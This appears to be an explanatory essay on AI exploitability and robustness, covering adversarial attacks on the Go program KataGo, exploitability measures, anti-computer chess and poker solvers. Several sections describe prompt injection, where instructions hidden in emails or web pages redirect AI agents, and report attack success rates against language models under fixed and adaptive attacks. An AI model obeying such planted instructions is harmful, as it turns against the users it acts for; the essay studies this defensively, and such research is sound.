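# Do exploitable AI systems give way to robust ones, and can the change be forecast?

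## What does it mean for an AI system to be exploitable or robust?

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep performing well when an opponent searches for its weaknesses. It differs from ordinary skill, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, can beat the best human professionals in even games. But Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned to beat it with a single trick involving a large ring of stones. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* placed him one level below the top amateur rank. According to *Human games*, the research team's own record of the matches, he won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a top human player would beat practically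 anyone. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu, who first developed KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Average-case performance is how well a system does against ordinary opponents or on ordinary inputs, while worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent or input that does the most damage. Tournament ratings and most benchmarks measure the average case, and their results depend on which opponents or questions they include.

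An exploit is a targeted strategy or input that makes a system fail far more often than its ordinary performance would suggest. A system is exploitable if a person or a program using little compute can find such exploits and repeat them. The strategy must be targeted, because a stronger player also beats a weaker one without using an exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for a circle of results to distinguish exploits from general strength: the program they trained beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs by a wide margin, and amateurs beat the program. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. A program that loses to novices cannot be winning through general strength, so it must be using a weakness particular to KataGo.

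The same terms apply to systems that do not play games. In a prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads it on a user's behalf carries them out. The usual measure for these systems is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail.

### Measuring exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, worst-case performance has an exact definition. Write v* for the value of the game to a player, meaning the average result that the player can secure when both sides play perfectly. Write π for the strategy under examination and b(π) for its best response, the strategy that wins the most against π when π stays fixed. Then, in the form that Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give for each player,

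exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v(π, b(π)) is the average result of π against its best response. A strategy with exploitability zero is an equilibrium strategy: no opponent, however well informed, can push its average result below the value of the game. Where the two seats differ, as when one player moves first, Timbers and colleagues average the figure over both. The values of the two seats are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and it is enough to know how much the best response wins from each side.

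Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and take a bot that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Suppose its usual opponents are fond of scissors and play it 50% of the time, with rock and paper at 25% each. Against them a throw of rock earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, paper earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and scissors earns nothing. Weighting these by how often the bot makes each throw gives

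0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.0625 per game.

Over a thousand games, the bot comes out about 62 points ahead. But against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses half the games and wins a quarter, for an average of −0.25 points per game. No opponent can do better, since always playing rock breaks even against the bot, always playing scissors loses, and any mixture earns a weighted average of the three. The value of the game is 0, so the bot's exploitability is 0.25.

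In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability has zero exploitability, but also gains no advantage over people who favor scissors. A bot that favors rock beats those people on average, but an opponent can exploit the same habit by playing paper. A long winning record against its usual opponents is therefore poor evidence of how the bot would do against a new opponent trying to exploit it.

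In larger games nobody can compute the best response exactly, because the calculation has to cover the whole tree of possible play, and Go has roughly 10^170 positions. Researchers instead train an attacker and measure how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because an attacker that plays by the rules can never win more on average than the worst-case opponent (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*). For example, if an attacker settles on playing half rock and half paper against the bot described above, it wins 0.125 per game, which is half the bot's true exploitability. Even a crude attacker can be informative. Lisý and Bowling used one to show that leading poker programs, almost level with one another in competition, were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

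An attacker that wins proves that a system has a weakness, but one that fails may just be a bad attacker, so the test gives only a lower bound on exploitability. When Timbers and colleagues used their learning method to attack their own chess program, the attacker beat an early version but never won a game against later ones. They suspected that, without any wins, it had no successes to learn from. It is unclear from this result whether the later versions were hard to exploit or the search stalled.

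The formula also fails to separate some strong programs from weak ones in games that end in a plain win or loss. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best response. The winning line is harder to find against the strong program, so in practice robustness has to be a matter of degree, relative to how much effort an opponent puts in.

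### How many tries, and by whom

Effort starts with the number of attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 50% chance in 69. If the defender cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693 tries for a 50% chance. Making that many tries is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand, but a small one for a script or for an attacker who sends the same poisoned email to a thousand inboxes.

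Comparisons between systems mean little unless they state k, the number of tries an attacker gets. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced results in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one try and 20.0% with fifteen. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time with fifteen tries, less often than a single try against Sol.

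Real attempts are seldom independent, though. For an earlier Claude model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would predict about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. One likely cause is that some targets are much harder than others. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time against half the targets and never against the rest, the average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts succeed against only 43% of the targets. The formula can also underestimate success when an attacker learns something from each failure.

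For that reason, researchers distinguish fixed attacks, which stay the same after a defence is built, from adaptive attacks, which are developed against that defence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested both on a version of KataGo that had trained on positions from the known exploit. The old attacking program won 0% of its games against this version, but 92% after further training against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same gap in language models. Their adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

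Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September of that year, reports both kinds of number and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. With fifteen attempts, prompt injections from a fixed set drawn from public competitions succeeded 1.0% of the time. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied an automated attacker that it had optimised on 40 coding scenarios, and gave it 200 tries at each. The attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40. Anthropic regards this as a very permissive test, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack. Every success came through Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's filters had diverted many of the requests, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Users would still have been exposed, because the diversion is part of the product.

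The attack success rate for a fixed number of tries can also change when the attacks are updated. Opus 5's rate for fifteen tries was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September on an enlarged version of the same benchmark, though other parts of the set-up had also changed.

### Two expectations

People who study these failures disagree about what normally happens after an exploit is discovered. Some expect systems to become robust as they become more capable and their makers repair known faults. The best reason for this view is that most exploits look like incompetence, which greater ability would remove as a by-product. For example, KataGo lost to the ring trick because it misevaluated a kind of position that human players judge easily. A program that evaluated such positions correctly could not be exploited this way.

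Training by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, should also make the program more robust. Wang and colleagues observe that a program trained this way tends to have already met the easy exploits and learned to resist them, and that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium strategy. They chose to attack Go programs partly because they expected this to be unusually hard.

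*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by Gleave and colleagues (2023) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, argues the contrary view that systems will stay exploitable unless somebody works on robustness as a problem in its own right. Their strongest evidence is that, to their knowledge, no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack, and every defence had either been broken or not yet faced a concerted effort to break it. They gave particular weight to a Go program that was defeated by such an attack even though it played far above human level, was trained solely to resist an opponent, and searched ahead before moving.

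They add two reasons why the record might continue. Systems built to be robust tend to score worse on ordinary inputs, a drop they call a robustness tax, so the most capable systems at any given time may be the vulnerable ones. Advances in machine learning also help attackers as well as defenders.

The record is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds. Successful attacks are more likely to be published than failed ones, and any defence that survives can be dismissed as not yet seriously attacked unless someone defines a serious attack beforehand. Still, later and larger trials have mostly had the same result. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

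Gleave and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem will be solved. They grant that capability often improves robustness, and that spending on defence will grow enormously once much of the economy depends on AI. They also cite cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades and then fell behind. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken by 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, was still believed secure when they wrote. They gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes the world economy), 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it would never be solved. They counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if many lesser exploits remained possible.

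Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well training a system on one exploit protects it against others. If the protection generalizes, each repair leaves fewer exploits for the next attacker, but otherwise the attacker needs only a variant of the old exploit, which may be easy to find.

### Four outcomes

A case is *closed* when no practical exploit is known any more. The most convincing evidence is a calculated exploitability close to zero, but only some games permit that calculation. In other cases, capable and motivated people must have attacked the current version adaptively and found nothing. A long run of failures by one method is not enough. Commenting in June on 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection, Willison (2026) accepted that training had made such attacks much harder but still saw no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. If an attack worked once in 2,000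 tries, 6,000 independent tries would all fail about 5% of the time, so the run only just rules out that rate, and only for the kinds of attack that people tried.

A case is *costlier* when exploits remain but take much more effort. Showing this requires testing attackers of similar quality against the older and newer systems and comparing how much effort they needed. Tseng and colleagues suggest three measures: whether the system still makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing power it takes to train an attacker that wins, and whether the system can overcome its weaknesses by thinking longer. Gleave and colleagues think ordinary software has already changed in this way. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let an outsider take full control, but most attackers can't find one.

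*Open* means that exploits still require few resources, and one repeatable demonstration against the current version is enough to establish this. The attacker might be a person with modest training. Pelrine described his trick, in Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. The attacker might also be a program that took a small fraction of the resources used to train its target. The outcome is still *open* if a repair stops the original exploit but a variant that requires few resources works.

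The remaining outcome, *untested*, applies when the owners of a system retired or replaced it before anyone searched for exploits again. The evidence is that the last serious attack came before the last version. Such a system doesn't count as closed, even though no working exploit is on record, because nobody was looking for one.

The same system can also resist attacks on one task and fail on another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Gray Swan's stronger attacker later succeeded against the same model in all 40 of its coding scenarios, even with Anthropic's additional filters on. The attackers may explain part of the difference. The coding attacker had practised on its targets. Opus 5 also had no failures in Anthropic's September browser test with its full safeguards on, but the attacks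 in that test had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

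## How did chess programs lose the weaknesses that people exploited?

For about thirty years, strong players beat chess programs that calculated far better than they did, by steering games into positions where calculation was of little use. The last well-known win of this kind came in 2008. Most of the weaknesses faded as programs became stronger in general, and fixes for individual faults played a smaller part.

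### How a classical engine chooses a move

A classical chess engine, the kind that dominated until the late 2010s, searches a tree of possible moves and replies to a limited depth, then uses an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stops. The function counts material, with a knight or bishop worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, and adjusts the total for features such as an exposed king. The engine plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent makes the best replies.

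Looking further ahead takes a chess program exponentially more computation. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) produces around 35^d positions. A method called alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the choice, and in the best case it cuts the number to roughly 35^(d/2). Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played the world champion Garry Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it could examine 36 billion, enough for almost 7 plies without pruning or almost 14 with perfect pruning. Even with perfect pruning, going from 14 plies to 20 would take about 43,000 times as many. Engines search checks and captures more deeply than quiet moves, which made slow, quiet plans a good way to attack them.

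The basic fault is the horizon effect, which Chess Programming Wiki traces to a 1973 work by the computer scientist Hans Berliner. An engine about to lose a piece may play delaying moves until the loss falls just beyond its search depth, and then treat the piece as safe. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) republished a 1983 trick that exploited this effect in a home chess computer. The computer's knight is stuck in a corner, but its pawns will win if the human takes the knight at once. The human instead moves their king one step away, and the computer gives up one pawn and then another to postpone the capture. When the human takes the knight, the computer has too few pawns left to win.

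Closed positions, where locked pawns leave the pieces little room, were hard for programs for a similar reason. A plan of ten moves by each side is 20 plies long, so the search did not reach its benefits. A program could score a slow build-up against the king as harmless until the attack was too strong to stop.

Searching deeper may not help a program recognize a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break despite its extra material. The chess writer Dana Mackenzie gave one such position to Fritz 9, a commercial program. After fifteen minutes it still showed White 2.6 pawns ahead, although White's rooks had no way into the game. A search of ordinary depth finds only moves that change nothing, and the evaluation function still counts the extra material.

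Engines also relied on an opening book, a stored list of good first moves. A human could play an odd early move that wasn't in the book, or find a line in it that led to a position the engine handled badly. Engines of the time didn't learn from their losses, so the same line could work again.

### The matches

David Levy, a Scottish international master, beat the leading program Chess 4.7 in 1978 and Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

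Kasparov lost his first game against Deep Blue in 1996 but won the match 4–2. In the last game he shut in several of its pieces on one side of the board, where they were useless. In the 1997 rematch he played unusual openings to try to get Deep Blue out of its opening book, and began one game by moving a pawn just one square. Deep Blue won 3½–2½. These openings didn't suit Kasparov either, and IBM's team could change the program between games to fix weaknesses he had found.

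The makers of Deep Fritz froze its code before its 2002 match against Vladimir Kramnik, and he had a copy to practise with for several months. He exchanged queens early to reduce the tactics and aimed for positions that rewarded planning. In the first game Fritz was a pawn ahead but couldn't use it because Kramnik had blockaded the position. Fritz had not predicted the blockade, and ChessBase admitted in *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) that its team couldn't repair the flaw during the match. ChessBase sells Fritz, so it had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

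Kramnik won the next two games, and the Fritz team responded by changing the openings. In ChessBase's *Fritz Tries a New Twist and Earns a Draw in Game 4* (2002), the programmer Frans Morsch said the team now knew to avoid queen exchanges as well as closed positions. Fritz won games five and six, partly because Kramnik blundered in one and, as ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002) reports, resigned the other in a position he could have defended. The match ended 4–4.

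The new openings had only hidden the fault. In November 2003 Kasparov played four games against X3D Fritz, a program from the Deep Fritz team. Levy, writing for ChessBase, criticised the team for allowing a blocked centre in game two, which Kasparov was slowly winning until he lost to a one-move blunder. In game three he got an even more closed position.

### How Kasparov beat X3D Fritz

Kasparov, playing White, pushed a pawn to c5 on move six and closed one side of the board. By move twelve he had another pawn on b6, at the head of a diagonal chain that cramped Black's pieces. Fritz, playing Black, had locked the centre by advancing its e-pawn. Its one good plan was to push the pawns in front of its king, starting with the f-pawn, to open lines there.

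Fritz never moved the f-pawn in 45 moves. In his notes to the game, the grandmaster Karsten Mueller asked whether the programmers had forbidden Fritz to "weaken" its king's position. A heavy penalty for an exposed king would explain this, because moving the pawn would lower the program's evaluation at once, while the benefit would come many moves later.

Kasparov took a pawn on a5, walked his king across the board to shelter behind his own pawns, and spent several moves ruling out tactics. Fritz moved its king back and forth between g8 and h8. By the time the Fritz team resigned, the program could not stop Kasparov from breaking through on the a-file. According to ChessBase, its evaluation still put him only about a pawn and a half ahead.

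Kasparov was the highest-rated player in the world, so his win could reflect general strength. The way Fritz lost is better evidence of a particular weakness. The Washington Times (2003) compared the game with one from 1948 in which Paul Keres won as Black from nearly the same position, and judged that few human players of any strength would have failed as Fritz did. Kasparov thought Black could have created counterplay with the f-pawn.

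### The last human wins

Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, lost 5½–½ in June 2005 to Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and custom hardware. Chess Scotland (2005) noted that he hadn't adopted an anti-computer style, so the score is weak evidence about whether that style would have worked. In *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'* (Arghandewal, 2005), Adams said that a program on a laptop might start making useless moves in a closed position. He said machines as powerful as Hydra could also play aimlessly, but they didn't make really big mistakes, and he never managed to reach a purely strategic position.

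Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in Bilbao on 21 November 2005 is the last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions.

In 2006, Kramnik returned to the quiet approach that had won him games against Fritz four years earlier, but it brought no wins against Deep Fritz 10. He drew four of the first five games and lost the other by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Needing a win in the last game, he chose a sharper opening and lost, which made the final score 4–2 to Fritz. The Washington Times (2006) described Fritz as highly skilled in the quiet positions Kramnik kept seeking.

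Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of 2008, in an online game with three minutes per player. As Copeland recounts in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns blocked the whole board. He then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rooks are of little use without open lines, but Rybka's evaluation counted the extra material as a winning advantage.

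A blocked position would normally end in a draw, because either player can claim one after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As the limit approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid the draw and opened its own position. Nakamura broke through and checkmated it after 271 moves. The evaluation error did more harm than a missed win, because it led the engine to take risks in a position that it couldn't win.

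Deep Blue first beat a reigning world champion in a tournament-speed game in 1996 and in a match in 1997. Ponomariov's win came eight years after that match, and Nakamura's eleven years after it. The lack of later wins partly reflects a lack of attempts, because people had less reason to keep trying and the 2006 match was the last major one between a human and a computer.

### What closed the gap

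Nakamura tried his method again in 2014, in a four-game match against Stockfish, a free engine that had become the strongest in the world. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Nakamura had Rybka's help in the first two games and an extra pawn, but no computer, in the last two. In game two he closed all the lines of attack and seemed to be waiting for Stockfish to weaken its own position as the 50-move limit approached. But on move 115 he opened the position because Rybka's analysis showed that White would soon break through. He couldn't set up a fortress and resigned on move 147. He lost the match 3–1, though Klein thought he could have drawn all four games.

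This match helps narrow down the possible causes, because Stockfish played without an opening book or endgame tables and didn't yet have a neural network. The remaining causes are deeper search, from faster hardware and better pruning, and a better handwritten evaluation function. One match can't show how much each contributed.

Faster search had dealt with the simplest tricks. When Friedel tried to recreate another of his 1983 horizon positions, a small engine running in a web page won even with only a thousandth of a second per move.

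Endgame tables removed the search horizon in positions with only a few pieces. Programmers build the tables by working backwards from checkmate and storing the exact result of every such position. An engine that reaches one can look up the result instead of estimating it. Deep Fritz used tables for up to five pieces in 2006, and by 2018 tables covered up to seven.

Chess programs began using neural networks to evaluate positions after people had stopped beating them. In late 2017 AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained through self-play, beat Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. Stockfish adopted a small neural network in version 12, in 2020, and *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain at roughly 130 Elo. On the Elo scale, the standard rating system, a player who is D points ahead is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game,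 so a 130-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.68 points per game.

The networks also made engines more accurate in positions that older engines evaluated poorly. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) tested later versions of Stockfish on critical positions from AlphaZero's games. In one game, Stockfish 8 made a bad move. The last version without a network estimated that the move worsened Stockfish 8's position by 0.25 pawns, while Stockfish 14, which uses a network, estimated 1.12 pawns.

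Chess engines became much stronger overall during the whole period. *PAWN* (2026) gives ratings of 2747 for the first Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. By the formula above, the older version would score about 0.4 points in a hundred games against the newer one. An engine that much stronger can have blind spots and still win, because its opponent usually loses before it can exploit them.

Repairs aimed at a single fault worked less well. The opening changes of 2002 helped Fritz for half a match, and a year later Kasparov found the same weakness. Mackenzie suggested that a programmer could add a routine to detect blockades, but he expected trouble with almost blocked positions, because the routine would need a rule for when to take effect. Such work continues, and Chessify's *stockfish 18 available for online analysis* lists better fortress detection among that version's improvements, though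 Chessify sells access to the engine and gives no measurement of the improvement.

### What remains in current engines

Fortresses can still mislead the best engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated itself as 7 pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above 3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes several fortresses in a set of puzzles that are unusually hard for engines.

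Leela also evaluates some positions inconsistently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of pairs of positions that should receive the same score, and found some pairs whose scores clearly differed. Leela examined only 400 positions per move in those tests, far fewer than in tournament play, so the errors may matter less in a real game.

Exploiting such an error in a game is much harder than finding it. Leela is far stronger than any human, and it only drew the fortress game. A person would first have to reach a suitable position without losing, against an engine that gets stronger every year. Stockfish's developers say version 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and version 19 has since added up to 44 Elo. Recent human successes have needed a large handicap. In *Smerdon Beats Komodo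 5-1 With Knight Odds*, for instance, grandmaster David Smerdon started every game a knight ahead.

Other engines do beat Stockfish. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, using a new type of network, beat it in the final of an online cup and won two other events. The network had raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo, so greater general strength is enough to explain the win over Stockfish.

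A draw by fortress is also a less serious failure than a loss. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, an engine that fails to break a fortress wastes a winning position but still gets a result equal to the value of the game, so that failure alone doesn't make it exploitable in the mathematical sense. Rybka's loss to Nakamura did show that it was exploitable, because a loss is below that value.

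Chess programs have become harder to exploit. Nakamura beat one by blocking the position in 2008 but lost with the same approach in 2014, even with an engine helping him, and nobody has reported a comparable human win since. There is less evidence that the programs' weaknesses are gone. Engines still misjudge fortresses, and no one has published a sustained attack on a current version of Stockfish like the one that defeated KataGo at Go.

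### Checkers and Arimaa

Checkers went further than chess. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on the program Chinook in 1989. Its main opponent was Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in four decades. In a 1990 game, Tinsley said after Chinook's tenth move that it would regret the move, and the program resigned 26 moves later. Its search had not looked nearly far enough ahead to find the loss. Tinsley won their 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. He withdrew from their 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws, and died the following year.

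The matches therefore never established whether the best human could still beat Chinook. Schaeffer's team answered the question by calculation. They built tables of the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in the tables. A proof that one side can avoid losing must cover every move by the opponent but needs only one adequate reply to each, so the team could examine about 10^14 of the roughly 5 × 10^20 positions.

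"Checkers Is Solved" (2007) showed that checkers is a draw with perfect play. A program that follows the proof can't lose from the starting position, so its exploitability is zero and checkers is *closed*. Chess has roughly 10^44 positions, far too many for the same method.

Arimaa is a board game that Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed after Kasparov's defeat to be easy for people and hard for computers. It uses a chess set, but each turn consists of up to four steps, which gives a player around 17,000 choices in a typical position. A program looking three turns ahead would have about 5 trillion sequences to consider. Players choose their own starting arrangement, so opening books are of little use. Endgame tables don't help much either, because games can end with most of the pieces still on the board.

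Syed offered a prize of about $10,000 to the first program that could beat three strong human players on ordinary hardware before 2020. Humans won the challenge every year from 2004 to 2014. In 2015 Sharp, a program by David Wu, won seven of its nine games and took the prize. Wu later developed KataGo. Sharp used alpha-beta search like the classical chess engines, but it ranked the possible turns by patterns learned from expert games and concentrated on the most promising ones.

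Strong Arimaa players could practise against the finalist programs before each year's challenge match. In 2015 that was no longer enough to win the match, though they still took two games from Sharp, the program that beat them. The challenge ended once the prize was claimed, so nobody had the same incentive to keep looking for a reliable way to beat Sharp.

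## When can a program's exploitability be measured and driven close to zero?

In checkers both players see the whole board, so a program needs only one good reply to each move to be unbeatable. Poker players hide their cards from each other, and if someone bet only with strong hands, opponents would soon learn to fold to every bet. A good poker strategy therefore mixes its actions at random, like the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers have also tracked exploitability more exactly in poker than in any other game, over several generations of programs.

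Most of this work concerns heads-up Texas hold'em, the two-player form. Each player gets two private cards, up to five shared cards appear during the hand, and the players bet in four rounds. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player may bet any number of their chips.

Exploitability is measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and the small blind is half as much. Players alternate between them, so someone who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb on half the hands and 500 on the other half, an average of 750 mbb/h. Good professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

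### How a program learns from regret

Most of the strongest poker programs since 2007 have used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Regret is how much more a player would have won by using the best fixed strategy in hindsight against the same opponent play.

Suppose a program plays rock and its opponent plays paper, so the program scores −1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the program's regrets, the points it would have gained by switching, are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round it chooses moves in proportion to their regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. After every round it adds the new regrets to a running total for each move and recalculates the probabilities from those totals,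 ignoring any move whose total is negative. If no total is positive, it chooses among all three moves with equal probability.

CFR does this separately at every decision point in poker. A decision point groups together all the situations that look the same to a player because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Two copies of the program play each other with their current strategies.
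2. At each decision point I, the algorithm calculates how much more the player would have won by taking action a there and then playing as usual.
3. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to I if the player tried to get there. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption.
4. It averages the results over all rounds so far to get the regret R(I, a), and updates the strategy.

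Writing R⁺ for the regret with negative values replaced by zero, the new probability of action a is

σ(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ_b R⁺(I, b),

where the sum runs over all the actions available at I. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the largest positive regrets at the separate decision points. The algorithm can therefore reduce each one on its own. After T rounds, the player's average regret is at most

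Δ × N × √A / √T,

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst possible results, N is the number of decision points and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving this limit takes four times as many rounds.

Low regret leads to low exploitability through a short argument. Call the players 1 and 2, and let m be the average amount that player 1 won per round, so that player 2 averaged −m. If player 1's average regret is R₁, no fixed strategy would have earned more than m + R₁ against the strategies player 2 actually used. Player 2's average strategy is a mixture of those, so no strategy can earn more than m + R₁ against it either. In the same way, no strategy can earn more than −m + R₂ against player 1's average strategy. Exploitability averages the best response's winnings over the two seats, so m cancels out:

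exploitability ≤ (R₁ + R₂) / 2.

As both regrets shrink towards zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium. Each average has to give more weight to rounds in which that player's own strategy was more likely to reach the decision point.

Plain self-play has no such guarantee. If each new version learns only to beat the latest one, a program that always plays rock is followed by one that always plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. A developer who compared only neighbouring versions would see steady progress, because each version beats its predecessor in every game. But each version also loses every game to its best response, so exploitability stays at 1, the highest possible value. The average over a full cycle plays all three moves equally often and has exploitability zero. Such cycles are common in practice. *ApproxED* (2023), which proposes a method of reducing exploitability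 directly, describes cycling or divergence as the usual problem with earlier techniques for finding equilibria.

### Limit hold'em

For years nobody knew how exploitable the limit programs were. A straightforward calculation of the best response would have to visit about 9 × 10^17 states of the game, which would take ten years at three billion a second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) wrote a program that stepped through the possible sequences of bets and shared cards, handling all the possible private hands together at each point. It also merged deals that differed only in their suits. With 72 processors, the exact calculation took just over a day.

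Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had measured exploitabilities of 135 to 422 mbb/h. The competition results gave little indication of this range. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300 mbb/h, while a version of Hyperborean that lost to it by only about 3 mbb/h was exploitable for 135 mbb/h. PULPO, which was exploitable for 399 mbb/h, won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings. Its designers accepted higher exploitability in return for larger winnings from weak opponents.

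Programs could also beat people while remaining highly exploitable. Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008 with an exploitability of about 235 mbb/h, nearly five times the win rate a professional aims for. But Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent who didn't know a program's strategy in advance could win close to its full exploitability.

Much of the exploitability came from simplifying the game. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, too many for the computers of the time, so programmers grouped similar hands and solved the smaller, abstract game. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced exploitability to 2.2 mbb/h within one such game, but the same research group's 2007 CFR programs were exploitable for more than 275 mbb/h in real hold'em. Johanson and colleagues found that, as training continued, exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then crept upwards,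 although it was still falling in the abstract game.

Progress was fast once researchers could measure it. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compared their group's earlier programs with Cepheus, the program they had used to essentially solve the game. The figures are losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h).

| Program | Year | Loss to best response | Loss to Cepheus |
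|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 program was the most exploitable, yet it lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did. Its makers had solved the abstract game in separate pieces, which let them divide hands into finer groups. The finer groups helped in ordinary play, but solving the game in pieces removed the guarantee against a worst-case opponent.

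Cepheus didn't group hands by strength. It used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero so that an action that has done badly comes back into use as soon as it proves useful. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each and needed 10.9 terabytes of disk space. CFR+ also worked better than the theory guaranteed. The team computed the average strategy but discarded it because it was more exploitable than the latest one.

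Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because 0.986 is not quite zero. They imagined someone playing the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation), so over such a lifetime the average result would still be uncertain by

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand,

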